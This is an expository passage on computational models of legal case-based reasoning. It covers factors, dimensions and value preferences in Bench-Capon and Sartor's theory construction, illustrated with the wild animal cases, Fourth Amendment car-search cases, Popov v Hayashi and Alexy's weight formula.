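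Factors also remove arguments about degree. In HYPO, Crown could argue that it told only seven outsiders its secret, while the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* told 100. CATO records both disclosures as the same factor. Bench-Capon and Sartor give a variation on *Pierson* in which the hunter wounds the fox, though not mortally, before the stranger takes it. If the analyst records only that the hunter lacked possession, the case looks identical to *Pierson* and he must lose. With a dimension running from no contact to capture, he can argue that wounding the animal gave him a better claim than Post had. Bench-Capon thinks that where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other should be part of the argument, but with factors the analyst decides this beforehand.

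Factors in the hierarchy can also conflict. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If the plaintiff waived confidentiality, the waiver cancels the defendant's agreement not to disclose. Others are harder. If a defendant deceived the plaintiff and also reverse-engineered the product, the deception supports a finding of questionable means and the reverse engineering opposes it. Bench-Capon thinks there may be no general answer, and that someone may have to go back to the particular case's facts, which CATO does not have.

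Even a rule that sounds obvious can fail. Another student in the early trial reasoned that security measures become irrelevant once the secret is out, so the defendant should win every case that involves both security measures and a disclosed secret. He searched CATO's case base and was surprised to find that plaintiffs had won some of these cases.

Aleven and Ashley built CATO to produce arguments, though researchers later adapted it to predict outcomes. CATO can show the distillery's lawyer how to make the lack of restricted materials look serious and Mason's lawyer how to make it look minor. The user still has to decide whether the distillery's breach of confidence should be enough for Mason to win, even though the distillery could have worked out the recipe from the drink.

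## Inferring values from decisions and building a theory

CATO can list the factors favouring Mason and those favouring the distillery, but the list does not rank one reason above another. Berman and Hafner made this criticism in their 1993 paper on the wild animal cases. Bench-Capon's *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner* describes it as one of three papers in which they examined what programs lose when they reduce a case to its factors. The other two dealt with the procedural context of a ruling and the order in which precedents arrive. The 1993 paper dealt with the purposes of the law, and Bench-Capon calls it enormously influential.

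### Where the argument stops

Bench-Capon's *The Missing Link Revisited* (2002) uses HYPO's three parts to retell the argument that Berman and Hafner wrote for the defendant in *Young*. The defendant cites *Pierson*, and the plaintiff answers with *Keeble*. The defendant then distinguishes *Keeble*, because the plaintiff in *Young* did not own the water and the defendant was a business competitor, whereas the defendant in *Keeble* had acted out of malice. After all three parts, the judge still has no reason to follow one precedent over the other.

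Berman and Hafner found the missing reason in what the judges had written about purposes. They contrasted Tompkins's concern for certainty with Holt's remark that there was "great reason to give encouragement" to decoy ponds, because these supplied the nation's markets. Protecting Keeble's livelihood was also compatible with certainty, since the court could use the fact that people paid for his ducks as a clear test of whether his activity deserved protection. In *Young* the same fish reach the market whichever man lands them, so the need for certainty is the only reason left for deciding the case.

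Purposes also help to explain how the defendant's two distinctions differ. The point about land makes *Keeble* less useful to the plaintiff but gives the court little reason to favour the defendant. The point about competition takes away the plaintiff's best reason for winning.

### Translating precedents into rules

To build purposes into a formal model, researchers first needed a way to state in logic what a precedent establishes. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor supplied one in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game* (1998), which turns each precedent into two conflicting defeasible rules and a priority between them. One rule gives all the factors that favoured the plaintiff as a reason for the plaintiff to win, and the other does the same for the defendant. The priority records which rule prevailed in court.

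*Keeble*, for example, becomes:

- If the plaintiff was earning a living and was on his own land, the plaintiff wins.
- If the plaintiff did not possess the animals, the defendant wins.
- The rule about living and land prevails over the rule about possession.

This translation is cautious because the winning rule contains every factor in the winner's favour, so it applies only to later plaintiffs who have all of them. *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (Bench-Capon, 1999) shows how much follows if an extra factor for one side always strengthens that side's case. Suppose A, B and C favour the plaintiff and D, E and F favour the defendant. A plaintiff with A, B and C has beaten a defendant with D and E, and a defendant with D and E has beaten a plaintiff with only A. A new plaintiff with A, B and C must then beat a defendant with only E, a fortiori,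 because this defendant has a weaker case than the one who lost. But if the new plaintiff has A and B and the defendant has D and E, neither precedent settles the case. The earlier plaintiff may have needed C to win, or adding B to A may be enough to reverse the other result.

The assumption that extra factors favouring one side can only strengthen that side's case can fail. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Factors, Issues and Values* (2015), repeat an example about Henry, who dislikes jogging in the heat and dislikes jogging in the rain, but likes jogging when it is both hot and raining. Two reasons against jogging combine into a reason for it. A fortiori reasoning therefore requires factors that do not combine in this way.

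To get beyond a fortiori cases, a party has to broaden a rule by dropping one of its conditions. Prakken's lecture slides *Formalizing Practical Argumentation* (1998) illustrate this with a dispute over whether someone has changed domicile for tax purposes. One rule lists a domestic company, a short absence and domestic citizenship as reasons for finding no change. A party can drop the citizenship condition and apply the broader rule to a foreigner. The opponent can then draw a distinction by adding a rule that blocks the broadened one when the person is not a citizen.

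The dispute over whether *Keeble* protects only a man on his own land takes the same form, and the logic allows both moves. Bench-Capon took the rules from *Pierson* and *Keeble* and tried adding each possible priority for *Young*, with either the plaintiff's reasons outweighing the defendant's or the reverse. Neither addition produced a contradiction, so the precedents are compatible with either result.

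### Why precedents run out

Only two precedents bear on *Young*, but a much larger case base has the same problem. CATO's case base had 148 cases, described using 13 factors for each side. Each side's factors can form 2¹³ = 8,192 sets, and any set on one side could in principle meet any set on the other. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that this gives 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible comparisons.

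One precedent settles more than one comparison. *Boeing*, which Mason's lawyer cited in the cocktail case, had five factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. It governs every case that has at least those five plaintiff factors and no defendant factors beyond those two. Such a case may also have any of the other eight plaintiff factors, and it may have either, both or neither of the two defendant factors, so *Boeing* settles 2⁸ × 2² = 1,024 comparisons. If all 148 cases settled that many without overlap, they would cover about 0.2 per cent of all possible comparisons.

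These figures exaggerate the practical problem. Most of the 67 million combinations will never arise in court, because real disputes have a handful of factors, not 20. Some combinations are impossible, since a plaintiff cannot have both taken precautions and taken almost none. But even with few factors, precedents can leave many comparisons unsettled. Bench-Capon's example has three factors a side and 64 possible comparisons, and his two precedents settle fewer than ten.

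Describing cases more abstractly reduces the number of possible comparisons, but it also loses some distinctions. CATO has 11 abstract factors, which allow 2,048 comparisons, still many more than its precedents. Merging bribery, theft and deception into one abstract factor probably does little harm. But CATO also groups a secret that the plaintiff disclosed in a public forum with a secret that particular competitors already knew, and these may deserve different weight.

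### Attaching a value to each factor

Bench-Capon and Sartor's remedy is to record, for each factor, the value that a court promotes by deciding for the side the factor favours. They describe the animal cases like this:

| Factor | Side favoured | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did not possess the animal | defendant | less litigation |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | plaintiff | productivity |
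| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | enjoyment of property |
| Defendant was earning a living | defendant | productivity |

On this account, if the plaintiff's living outweighed his lack of possession in *Keeble*, then the court preferred promoting productivity to reducing litigation. That preference can apply to a dispute with different factors. Suppose villagers are netting fish to restock an empty river when a stranger drives the fish away. The villagers are not earning a living, so the rule from *Keeble* does not cover them. But if restocking a river also promotes productivity, the preference from *Keeble* supports them.

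There are fewer values than factors, so there are fewer comparisons to make. A later experiment on trade secrets used five values, so each side has 32 possible sets of values, and there are 1,024 possible comparisons between them. A modest number of precedents can settle a useful share of these, especially if the values have a fixed order.

The saving depends on treating all factors that promote a value as interchangeable. The villagers' fish might matter far less to the economy than Keeble's ducks did, and the possession rule might matter far more at sea than beside a pond. The basic model cannot express either difference. Bench-Capon and Sartor knew this and left open whether values come in degrees, and the wider question of how to rank one set of values against another.

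### What a theory contains

In the model, a factor description is a triple ⟨f, o, v⟩, which means that factor f favours outcome o and that deciding for o when f is present promotes value v. Each row of the table above is a factor description.

A rule is a pair ⟨F, o⟩, where F is a set of factors that all favour outcome o. Under the rule, those factors together are a reason for o. For any rule r, V(r) is the set of values that its factors promote. For example, the rule "if the plaintiff was earning a living and was on his own land, the plaintiff wins" promotes productivity and enjoyment of property.

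One rule attacks another if they lead to opposite outcomes. Rule r₁ defeats rule r₂ if r₁ attacks r₂ and the theory does not prefer r₂ to r₁. So when two applicable rules conflict and the theory prefers neither, they defeat each other and the theory gives no answer.

An axiom connects the ranking of rules to the ranking of values:

r₁ is preferred to r₂ if and only if V(r₁) is preferred to V(r₂).

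The axiom lets a lawyer infer a preference between values from a decision in which one rule prevailed over another, and then use that preference to infer which of two other rules should prevail. If two rules promote exactly the same values, neither can outrank the other, because the model does not allow a set of values to be preferred to itself. So if only the plaintiff's and the defendant's livelihoods are at stake, neither side's rule outranks the other's.

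A theory consists of cases, factor descriptions, rules, rule preferences and value preferences. It explains a case if it includes the case with a particular outcome, it contains a rule for that outcome whose factors are all present in the case, and no other rule in the theory that applies to the case defeats that rule.

Both parties draw on the same background of cases and factor descriptions, but each can leave out precedents or factors that seem irrelevant. The current case appears in the background twice, once with each outcome, and each party includes the version it wants the court to adopt. Each party then has to build a theory that explains that outcome and preferably the precedents too.

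### Eight ways to build a theory

Each party starts with an empty theory and builds it up with eight operations, which Bench-Capon and Sartor call constructors:

- *Include-case* adds a case from the background.
- *Include-factor* adds a factor description, along with the simple rule that the factor by itself is a reason for the side it favours.
- *Factors-merging* combines rules for the same side into one rule that requires all their factors.
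- *Rule-broadening* drops one or more factors from a rule so that it covers more cases.
- *Preferences-from-case* looks at a decided case in which two conflicting rules apply, and adds a preference for the rule on the winning side. It also adds the matching preference between values.
- *Rule-preference-from-value-preference* uses a value preference already in the theory to rank two rules.
- *Arbitrary-rule-preference* ranks two rules without support from a precedent or an existing value preference, and adds the matching value preference.
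- *Arbitrary-value-preference* ranks values without such support.

Rule-broadening is not strictly necessary, because a party could build the broader rule from single-factor rules. Bench-Capon and Sartor kept it because lawyers often argue by broadening rules.

Building a theory depends mostly on preferences-from-case, which uses abduction, or inferring what must be true to explain a known fact. If a theory contains two rules that conflict in *Keeble*, and the plaintiff won, the theory can explain the result only if the plaintiff's rule ranks higher. Bench-Capon and Sartor compare this to the way observations support a scientific theory. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that the inference depends on which rules are already in the theory, so two parties can infer different preferences from the same decision, as they do in *Young*.

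Bench-Capon and Sartor wrote these operations as a Prolog program. The user chose each step from a menu. The program checked that the step was valid and listed the cases that the resulting theory explained, but it did not search for good theories. Researchers used its successor, CATE, for tests on trade secret cases.

### Competing theories of *Young*

Bench-Capon and Sartor use the constructors to argue both sides of *Young*. The labels in the table are theirs.

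| Theory | Side | Factors included | Value preferences | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | defendant | no possession | none | *Pierson*, *Young* |
| T2 | plaintiff | no possession; plaintiff's living | productivity over less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| T3a | defendant | no possession; plaintiff's living; plaintiff's land | none | *Pierson* |
| T3b | defendant | no possession; plaintiff's living; plaintiff's land | productivity and property together over less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble* |
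| T3c | defendant | no possession; plaintiff's living; plaintiff's land | productivity and property together over less litigation; less litigation over productivity | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| T4b | defendant | no possession; plaintiff's living; defendant's living | productivity over less litigation; productivity and less litigation together over productivity | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |

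The defendant begins with T1, which includes *Pierson* and the single rule that the defendant wins if the plaintiff did not possess the animal. No other rule in T1 conflicts with this one, so T1 explains *Pierson* and decides *Young* for the defendant without needing any preferences. But T1 leaves out *Keeble*, where the same rule would have given the wrong result.

The plaintiff answers by adding *Keeble* and the factor that the plaintiff was earning a living. In *Keeble* the rule about earning a living conflicts with the rule about possession. Since the plaintiff won, preferences-from-case ranks the first rule higher, and so ranks productivity above less litigation. The same two rules apply in *Young*, so the plaintiff should win there too. The resulting theory, T2, explains both precedents, and its one preference comes from a decided case. That makes it a good theory, provided the court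 agrees that two differences are irrelevant: Keeble was on his own land, and the defendant in *Young* was also working.

The defendant can challenge either omission. If he starts with the land, the result is T3a, which includes the plaintiff's living and his land as separate reasons but has no preferences. So in *Keeble*, the rules for the plaintiff and the rule for the defendant defeat each other, and the same happens in *Young* with the rules about living and possession. T3a therefore explains only *Pierson*, and adding a relevant fact has left the defendant worse off than he was with T1.

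He repairs part of the damage with T3b. Factors-merging gives him a rule that a plaintiff who was earning a living and was on his own land wins. He then applies preferences-from-case to *Keeble* again, and this time the decision shows only that productivity and property together outweigh less litigation. The plaintiff in *Young* was not on his own land, so he cannot use the merged rule. In the model, the defendant distinguishes *Keeble* by explaining the decision in a way that no longer helps his opponent. T2's preference for productivity alone is still possible, but *Keeble* no longer requires it.

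T3b does not win the case for the defendant. In *Young*, the plaintiff's living still counts for him and his lack of possession counts for the defendant, and T3b includes no preference between them. The defendant therefore has to add that less litigation matters more than productivity by itself. The resulting theory, T3c, explains all three cases. But neither *Pierson* nor *Keeble* supports the new preference, because Post was not earning a living and Keeble had the advantage of his land. The preference is arbitrary, and by adding it the defendant merely asserts the point in dispute.

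An arbitrary preference is still useful to the judge because it shows what the defendant is asking the court to accept. If the court rules for him on this basis, *Young* becomes a precedent for the preference, and a later defendant can rely on the case instead of assuming the preference arbitrarily.

The defendant does better to accept the preference that the plaintiff drew from *Keeble* and challenge T2's other omission, by adding his own living and leaving out the land. This is not enough by itself, because the rules about the two men's livings defeat each other and his rule about possession still ranks below the plaintiff's. So he merges his two reasons into one rule, that the defendant wins if the plaintiff did not possess the animal and the defendant was earning a living. The merged rule promotes both productivity and less litigation, while the plaintiff's rule promotes only productivity.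 The defendant wins because T4b ranks the pair of values above the single one.

No precedent supports that ranking either, so the model counts it as arbitrary. It is much easier to accept than the one in T3c, because the defendant offers the same value as the plaintiff and another one. *Using values and theories to resolve disagreement in law* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2000) had 12 constructors, one of which ranked any set of values above every smaller set it contained. With that constructor, T4b would need no arbitrary ranking. *Theory Based Explanation of Case Law Domains* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2001) no longer included it, because promoting two incompatible values together could be worse than promoting one. Bench-Capon and Sartor still expected most people to accept a preference like the one in T4b.

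In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013), Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues reach the same result without merging rules. They remove any value that appears on both sides and compare the remaining values.

This is the best argument the model produces for the actual result. According to Bench-Capon and Sartor, Berman and Hafner seem to have thought the judges used this theory too. That is doubtful, because the court's stated reason, that the plaintiff could take possession only by closing his net, fits T1 at least as well. T4b also depends on the defendant having been at work. If he only disturbed the fish, as the Court of Appeal later summarized the case, a court might refuse to count that as earning a living. He would then have to rely on T3c, with its arbitrary preference, or on T1, which leaves out *Keeble*.

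### Who decides which value a factor promotes?

The model infers the ranking of values from decisions, but an analyst first has to link factors to values, and different analysts do this differently. In his 2002 article, Bench-Capon linked the plaintiff's lack of possession to both certainty and property. He was unsure whether to link the plaintiff's land to property, because wild animals wander and Hickeringill had fired his guns from his own land. A year later, he and Sartor linked possession only to less litigation, and linked land to property without reservation.

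In *Pierson*, Livingston argued that hunting foxes protects farmers' poultry, and Bench-Capon suggests that the analysis should perhaps have included a factor for the social value of Post's activity, which we can call pest control. Since Post lost, the case would then show that his lack of possession outweighed pest control. What we infer from this about the ranking of values depends on which value we take pest control to promote.

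If pest control promotes productivity, *Pierson* implies that less litigation ranks above productivity. This gives the defendant in *Young* a precedent for the preference he had to assert without support in T3c. The plaintiff can then keep T2 only by leaving pest control out, because a theory that ranked each value above the other would be inconsistent. If pest control instead promotes a separate value, such as the protection of farms, *Pierson* is no evidence about how productivity ranks, and T3c remains arbitrary. The two versions have the same facts and outcomes and differ only in the analyst's view of which value fox hunting promotes.

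So the objection that the analyst can influence the result is correct, but the cases limit that influence. Classing pest control under productivity affects what can be inferred from *Keeble* as well as from *Pierson*, and a larger case base would expose more of these connections. A classification that makes many decisions look inconsistent is probably wrong, or at least needs a defence, but three cases are too few to provide much of a check.

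The judges' opinions offer other evidence. Holt wrote about supplying markets and Tompkins about preventing quarrels, so the analyst did not invent the values of productivity and less litigation. But Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues point out that judges often say nothing about values, although judges in the higher courts are more likely to discuss them. The researchers also note that the duty to follow precedent gives courts a reason to treat the same factors consistently, but that no such duty connects decisions to values. A judge could accept the result in *Keeble* as binding and still reject everything the model infers from it about productivity.

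The link between a factor and a value depends partly on a factual claim, whose truth can change while the value stays the same. Bench-Capon and Sartor separate the judgement that productivity is worth promoting from the judgement that protecting hunters promotes it. They suggest that in a modern industrial country hunting may reduce productivity, because it drives away hikers and wildlife watchers and so harms hotels and guides. A court with unchanged priorities might then decide against a hunter on facts like those of an older case that a hunter won. The basic model can't represent this because it lacks factor descriptions that apply only for a certain period.

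In principle, then, the parties can argue about these links with evidence, but the basic model does not let them do so inside a theory. Factor descriptions belong to the shared background, so a party may leave one out but may not rewrite it. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), a later formalisation, writes the connections between facts, values and outcomes as explicit statements in logic. It also makes value preferences depend on the facts. Under one rule, reliance and responsibility outrank stability if the plaintiff owned the land and the defendant acted maliciously. This avoids assuming that one ranking suits every dispute, but a preference carries over only to cases where the same conditions hold, so each decision settles less.

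### Building factors from dimensions

The analyst also decides what counts as a factor. Bench-Capon and Sartor extend the model so that the parties can argue about this too. The background then contains dimensions instead of ready-made factors, and each party builds the factors it wants.

Their main example is the plaintiff's control over the animal, which has six positions: no contact, seen, started (driven from cover), wounded, mortally wounded and captured. A ruling for the plaintiff protects property more as the position nears "captured". A ruling for the defendant discourages litigation more as the position nears "no contact". If just seeing or chasing an animal gave a hunter rights, every hunter who missed one would have a reason to sue whoever caught it.

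To make a factor, a party picks a position on the dimension, a side, and one of the values that a ruling for that side promotes. The factor covers that position and every position more favourable to the chosen side. A plaintiff might create "sure of the catch", which covers "mortally wounded" and "captured". A defendant might create "no possession", which covers "mortally wounded" and everything short of it. Both factors apply to a mortally wounded animal. A theory may include both because they promote different values, but it may not include two factors that use the same dimension to promote the same value, since that would count one fact twice.

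This gives a hunter a way to answer *Pierson* when a stranger carries off the fox he wounded. The defendant cites the factor "no possession", which covers both Post's fox and the wounded one. The hunter, as plaintiff, replies with two factors. The first favours the defendant and covers every position up to "started", and the second favours the plaintiff and covers every position from "wounded" onwards. The first factor still explains why Post lost, since he had only started his fox, but it does not apply to a wounded animal.

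Motive can also be a dimension, and the choice of position on it reopens the argument about pest control. If the factor for the plaintiff's motive covers only people earning a living, it does not apply to Post. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest that it might also cover people acting out of concern for their neighbours, in which case it arguably does. Post and Keeble would then share the factor, but only Keeble won, so the factor could not explain the decision in *Keeble* by itself. The plaintiff's land, which T2 and T4b ignore, would have to be part of the explanation.

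This approach also avoids a difficulty Bench-Capon found in the 1998 translation. A precedent settles a fortiori cases only if adding a factor always makes a side stronger, and that fails when facts come in degrees. In a dispute about tax domicile, a taxpayer with a long absence and one other favourable factor may have a better or worse case than a taxpayer with a shorter absence and two such factors, and logic cannot rank them without a precedent. If a party turns the length of absence into a factor by setting a threshold, the comparison becomes simple again, and the other side can dispute the threshold.

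The analyst still has to choose the dimensions, order the positions along them and assign values to the two ends, all outside the argument. Bench-Capon and Sartor mention that the parties could do this as well, starting from unordered facts and ranking them by the values they serve, but they do not develop the idea. Without it, a defendant cannot argue within the model that a wounded fox is no closer to being caught than one that is running away.

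## Comparing sets of values

A decision for one party usually promotes several values, so a theory has to rank sets of values as well as single values. Bench-Capon and Sartor left open how to do this in general. When Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reviewed the proposals in 2015, none had won general acceptance.

### Four rules and a poacher

The three hunting cases are a weak test because almost any sensible rule gives the right winner. Bench-Capon and Sartor add a fourth, in which a poacher has caught a saleable animal on someone else's land. On their analysis, a ruling for the poacher promotes productivity and less litigation, while a ruling for the landowner promotes the enjoyment of property. Since most people disapprove of poaching, the landowner should win.

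The table applies several rules to all four disputes, using the ranking that Bench-Capon and Sartor assume when they discuss the poacher: property first, then productivity, then less litigation. The weights in the last two rows are invented but follow the same order.

| Rule | *Pierson* | *Keeble* | *Young* | Poacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or expected winner | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | landowner |
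| A set beats its own subsets | defendant | no answer | defendant | no answer |
| The set with more values wins | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | poacher |
| Prakken's rule | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | landowner |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 1 | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | landowner |
| Weights of 4, 3 and 2 | defendant | plaintiff | defendant | poacher |

The most cautious rule is that a set of values beats any smaller set it contains. This rule is enough to decide *Young*, but not cases like *Keeble*, where each side has a value the other lacks.

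Even this rule can fail, because values can interfere with each other. Suppose a town has one small lawn and values both quiet for readers and room for ball games. A ruling that allows reading and ball games at the same time may leave the readers without quiet and the players without room. The rule can reasonably be defended on the grounds that such a ruling doesn't really promote both values. But then the analyst has to know how far a ruling promotes each value before applying the rule, and the basic model records only whether it promotes the value at all.

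Counting the values on each side gives a winner or a tie, and the ranking can break ties. But counting lets the poacher win by two values to one. Bench-Capon and colleagues say counting suits values of nearly equal importance, where two lesser values always outweigh one greater value.

Prakken's *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) compares conflicting precedents by the values they advance, using only the ranking of those values. As Bench-Capon and Sartor state the rule, set A beats a different set B if, for every value found only in B, there is a higher-ranked value found only in A. Values found in both sets are ignored, and the highest-ranked remaining value decides the case. Because property ranks above productivity and less litigation, it beats the two together, and the poacher loses. If the values have a strict order, the rule ranks every pair of different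 sets.

Suppose a fisherman has closed his net around a season's catch and steps onto an empty private beach to haul it in. The owner of the beach claims the fish. The values are the same as in the poaching case, with productivity and less litigation on the fisherman's side and property on the owner's, so the owner wins under Prakken's rule. The owner would still win if the crew's safety and the village's survival were added to the fisherman's side, as long as property outranked each of them separately. Bench-Capon and Sartor suspected that several lesser values should sometimes defeat a greater one, and this looks like such a case.

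The poacher intrudes on the owner's property more than the fisherman does, because the poacher takes game and the fisherman leaves footprints. A rule based only on which values are present cannot distinguish the two cases.

The legal theorist Jaap Hage proposed in 2001 that values can be promoted with different strengths, and he did not assume a fixed order among them. His rules rank some sets of values and leave others incomparable. For example, a ruling that promotes two values strongly is better than one that promotes the same two weakly. But if one ruling does more for privacy and the other more for security, the rules may not rank them. Bench-Capon and Sartor call Hage's account "safe" and Prakken's "bold". A safe account suits an adviser who wants to know which points are beyond dispute. It helps a judge less, because a judge must also decide the cases it leaves open.

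Numerical weights make any two sets of values comparable, and they let several lesser values together outweigh a greater one. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon used them in a program for trade secret cases. Each value has a weight, and each factor has a number for how strongly it promotes its value, positive if it favours the plaintiff and negative if it favours the defendant. The program multiplies each factor's number by the weight of its value and adds up the products. The plaintiff wins if the total is above zero.

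The order of the values does not determine their weights. In the table, weights of 5, 3 and 1 and weights of 4, 3 and 2 put the values in the same order and fit the same three precedents, but they give different results for the poacher. Prakken's rule gives the same results as weights of 4, 2 and 1, because with those weights each value outweighs all the lower ones combined. So a modeller who uses this rule to avoid numbers still takes an extreme position on how much more one value matters than another.

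### Degrees of promotion

Bench-Capon and colleagues represent degrees of promotion without numbers. They add a fourth element to each factor description, recording whether the factor promotes its value weakly or strongly. CATO already had a similar distinction in its weak and strong links. A precedent then shows a preference between pairs of value and degree, such as strong promotion of one value over weak promotion of another.

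This preserves a fortiori reasoning. If a court has preferred value v₁ promoted to degree d₁ over value v₂ promoted to degree d₂, it must also prefer v₁ at degree d₃ over v₂ at degree d₄ whenever d₃ is at least d₁ and d₄ is at most d₂. It can still decide the other way if v₁ is promoted less than before, or v₂ more.

When values have degrees, there may also be no single ranking of them. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues report strong signs from experiments that a court may prefer a large gain in a lesser value to a small gain in a greater one. Precedents also settle a smaller share of the possible comparisons, because there are more sets of values to compare. With five values, each of which can be absent, weak or strong, each side has 3⁵ = 243 possible sets, and the number of possible comparisons rises from 1,024 without degrees to 59,049. Bench-Capon and colleagues put the number at about a million,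 since their sets can include the same value twice, once at each degree.

### Searching a car without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant. Since *Carroll* in 1925, the Supreme Court has allowed them to search a car on the road without one if they have good cause, because the car could be gone before a warrant arrived. This automobile exception sets privacy against urgency, and neither always wins. Bench-Capon and colleagues analyse a line of these cases by degrees:

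| Case | Values favouring the search | Values opposing the search | Search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carroll* (1925), car on a highway | urgency (strong) | privacy (weak) | yes |
| *Sanders* (1970s), suitcase placed in a car | urgency (strong) | privacy (weak), observance of the constitution (strong) | no |
| *Carney* (1985), motor home in a city car park | urgency (strong) | privacy (weak); the dissent adds observance (strong) | yes |
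| *Acevedo* (1991), container in a car | urgency (weak), clarity (strong) | privacy (weak), observance (strong) | yes |

Charles Carney was dealing drugs from a motor home parked in downtown San Diego. The majority treated the vehicle like the car in *Carroll*, so urgency prevailed. The dissenting judges said that police in the middle of a city could easily have obtained a warrant. In the model, they add a third value, scrupulous observance of the constitution, and rely on *Sanders*. In that case, the police had watched someone put an unlocked suitcase into a car, and could have stopped it and sought a warrant before the search became urgent.

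The majority's argument depends on how finely one measures the values at stake. Bench-Capon and colleagues acknowledge that the car park was less urgent than a highway and that a motor home is more private than a car. On a finer scale, the case for the search was therefore weaker than in *Carroll* on both values, and *Carroll* does not settle *Carney* a fortiori. It appears to do so only because the highway and the car park both count as "strong" on a scale with two degrees. The researchers present the analysis as an illustration and say that the real dispute may be about how strongly each decision promotes each value, which the model takes as given.

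In *Acevedo*, the Court complained that its earlier rule about containers gave privacy little protection and confused the police. Bench-Capon and colleagues represent this complaint by adding a new value, clarity, which lets them reconcile the result with *Sanders*. Adding a value can reconcile almost any two decisions, so it is persuasive only if the judges relied on that value, as they did in *Acevedo*.

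Settling the balance between values in advance also makes the law clearer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from definitional balancing, in which a constitutional court lays down a general principle that lower courts and legislatures can use to predict later results. If a rule says police may search containers in cars, an officer doesn't have to weigh privacy against urgency at the roadside. But the rule also applies in cases where a fresh weighing would have favoured privacy.

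Instead of sorting cases into weak and strong, a modeller can place them on a graph, with urgency on one axis and privacy on the other. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes fitting a line to the precedents to separate the cases each side won. In its simplest form the line is

a·D₁ + b·D₂ + c = 0,

where D₁ and D₂ are positions on the two dimensions and a, b and c are constants. The slope shows how much more of one consideration is needed to make up for less of the other.

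Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR* (case-based reasoning), apply this to disputes over tax domicile. A taxpayer's claim to have changed domicile is stronger after a longer absence and weaker if more of their income still comes from Britain. In their example, no claim succeeds with an absence of less than 12 months. After that, the share of income that a successful claimant may still earn in Britain rises steeply until 18 months, then more slowly until it levels off at 75 per cent at 30 months.

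Suppose the limit is 45 per cent at 18 months. Each extra month up to that point raises the limit by 7.5 percentage points, and each month after it by 2.5. Someone who has been away for 15 months can earn up to 22.5 per cent of their income in Britain, and someone who has been away for two years up to 60 per cent. Stability and engagement with the new country both matter throughout, and the court does not have to rank one above the other.

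Atkinson and Bench-Capon contrast this kind of balance with a true preference. Trade secrets law has such a preference, since useful information is valuable unless it is available elsewhere, no matter how useful it is. They also argue that a modeller can always break a dispute into steps that compare at most two considerations. That keeps the graphs readable, but someone has to choose which considerations to pair. Many different lines will also fit a handful of precedents, and a case like *Carney* may fall between those lines.

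### Dividing a baseball

A line on a graph still puts every case on one side or the other, but the judge in *Popov v Hayashi* (San Francisco, 2002) refused to choose a winner. Both men claimed the baseball that Barry Bonds hit for his record 73rd home run of the 2001 season. A ball from Mark McGwire's record season three years earlier had sold for $3 million. Alex Popov got his glove to Bonds's ball in the stands, but other fans knocked him down before he could complete the catch. The ball came loose, and Patrick Hayashi, who had taken no part in the attack, picked it up and pocketed it.

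Lawyers compared the ball to a wild animal, since nobody owned it once it left the field. Bench-Capon, in *Representing Popov v Hayashi with Dimensions and Factors*, finds that the factors from the hunting cases give Popov no arguments, because he never possessed the ball and was not earning a living. Those factors leave out that the interference with Popov was illegal and that Hayashi was innocent of it, the two facts that troubled the judge, Kevin McCarthy.

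Bench-Capon adds both facts and builds theories for each side in turn. Hayashi cites *Pierson*, where legal certainty prevailed over rewarding the hunter's effort. Popov answers that he was assaulted and that public order outranks certainty. Hayashi replies that he was blameless and that fairness outranks public order. If the judge accepts all these preferences, Hayashi should win. Judge McCarthy did treat fairness as the most important value, but he thought giving the ball to either man would be unfair to the other, so he ordered them to sell it and divide the proceeds equally.

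The basic model can't produce this result because it has only two outcomes and treats every factor as a reason for one of them. In McCarthy's reasoning, Hayashi's innocence blocked a ruling for Popov without being a reason to give Hayashi the whole ball, and the assault on Popov blocked a ruling for Hayashi. Bench-Capon suggests a logic with "defeaters", which are rules that prevent a conclusion without supporting its opposite.

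Even then, innocence does not always have this effect. In *Ghen v Rich* (1881), a whaler harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, and the man who found it sold it to Rich. Rich had not interfered with the hunt either, but the Massachusetts court relied on whaling custom and ruled for the whaler. Innocence seems to block the plaintiff's claim only when someone else's illegal act has spoiled the plaintiff's chance.

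Dividing the price of the baseball let McCarthy respect both claims in a way that no ranking of values could. This solution requires something that can be divided. It was not available in Carney's case, where the court had to find the search of his motor home either lawful or unlawful.

### Proportionality and Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts face such indivisible conflicts when a law limits a basic right for a public purpose, and many apply a proportionality test. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) sets out its steps. The law must have a legitimate purpose. It must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that purpose, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would have worked as well. The public benefit must also be proportionate to the harm done to the right. A court can reject a law as unsuitable or unnecessary without ranking the values, and has to weigh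 them against each other only at the last step.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy wrote this last step as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The subscripts stand for the two competing principles. I is how seriously a principle would suffer if the other prevailed, A is its importance in the abstract, and R is how reliable the relevant assumptions are. Alexy scores a light effect as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. Assumptions score 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are only not evidently false. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the second if it is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the principles are in stalemate and the legislature may choose.

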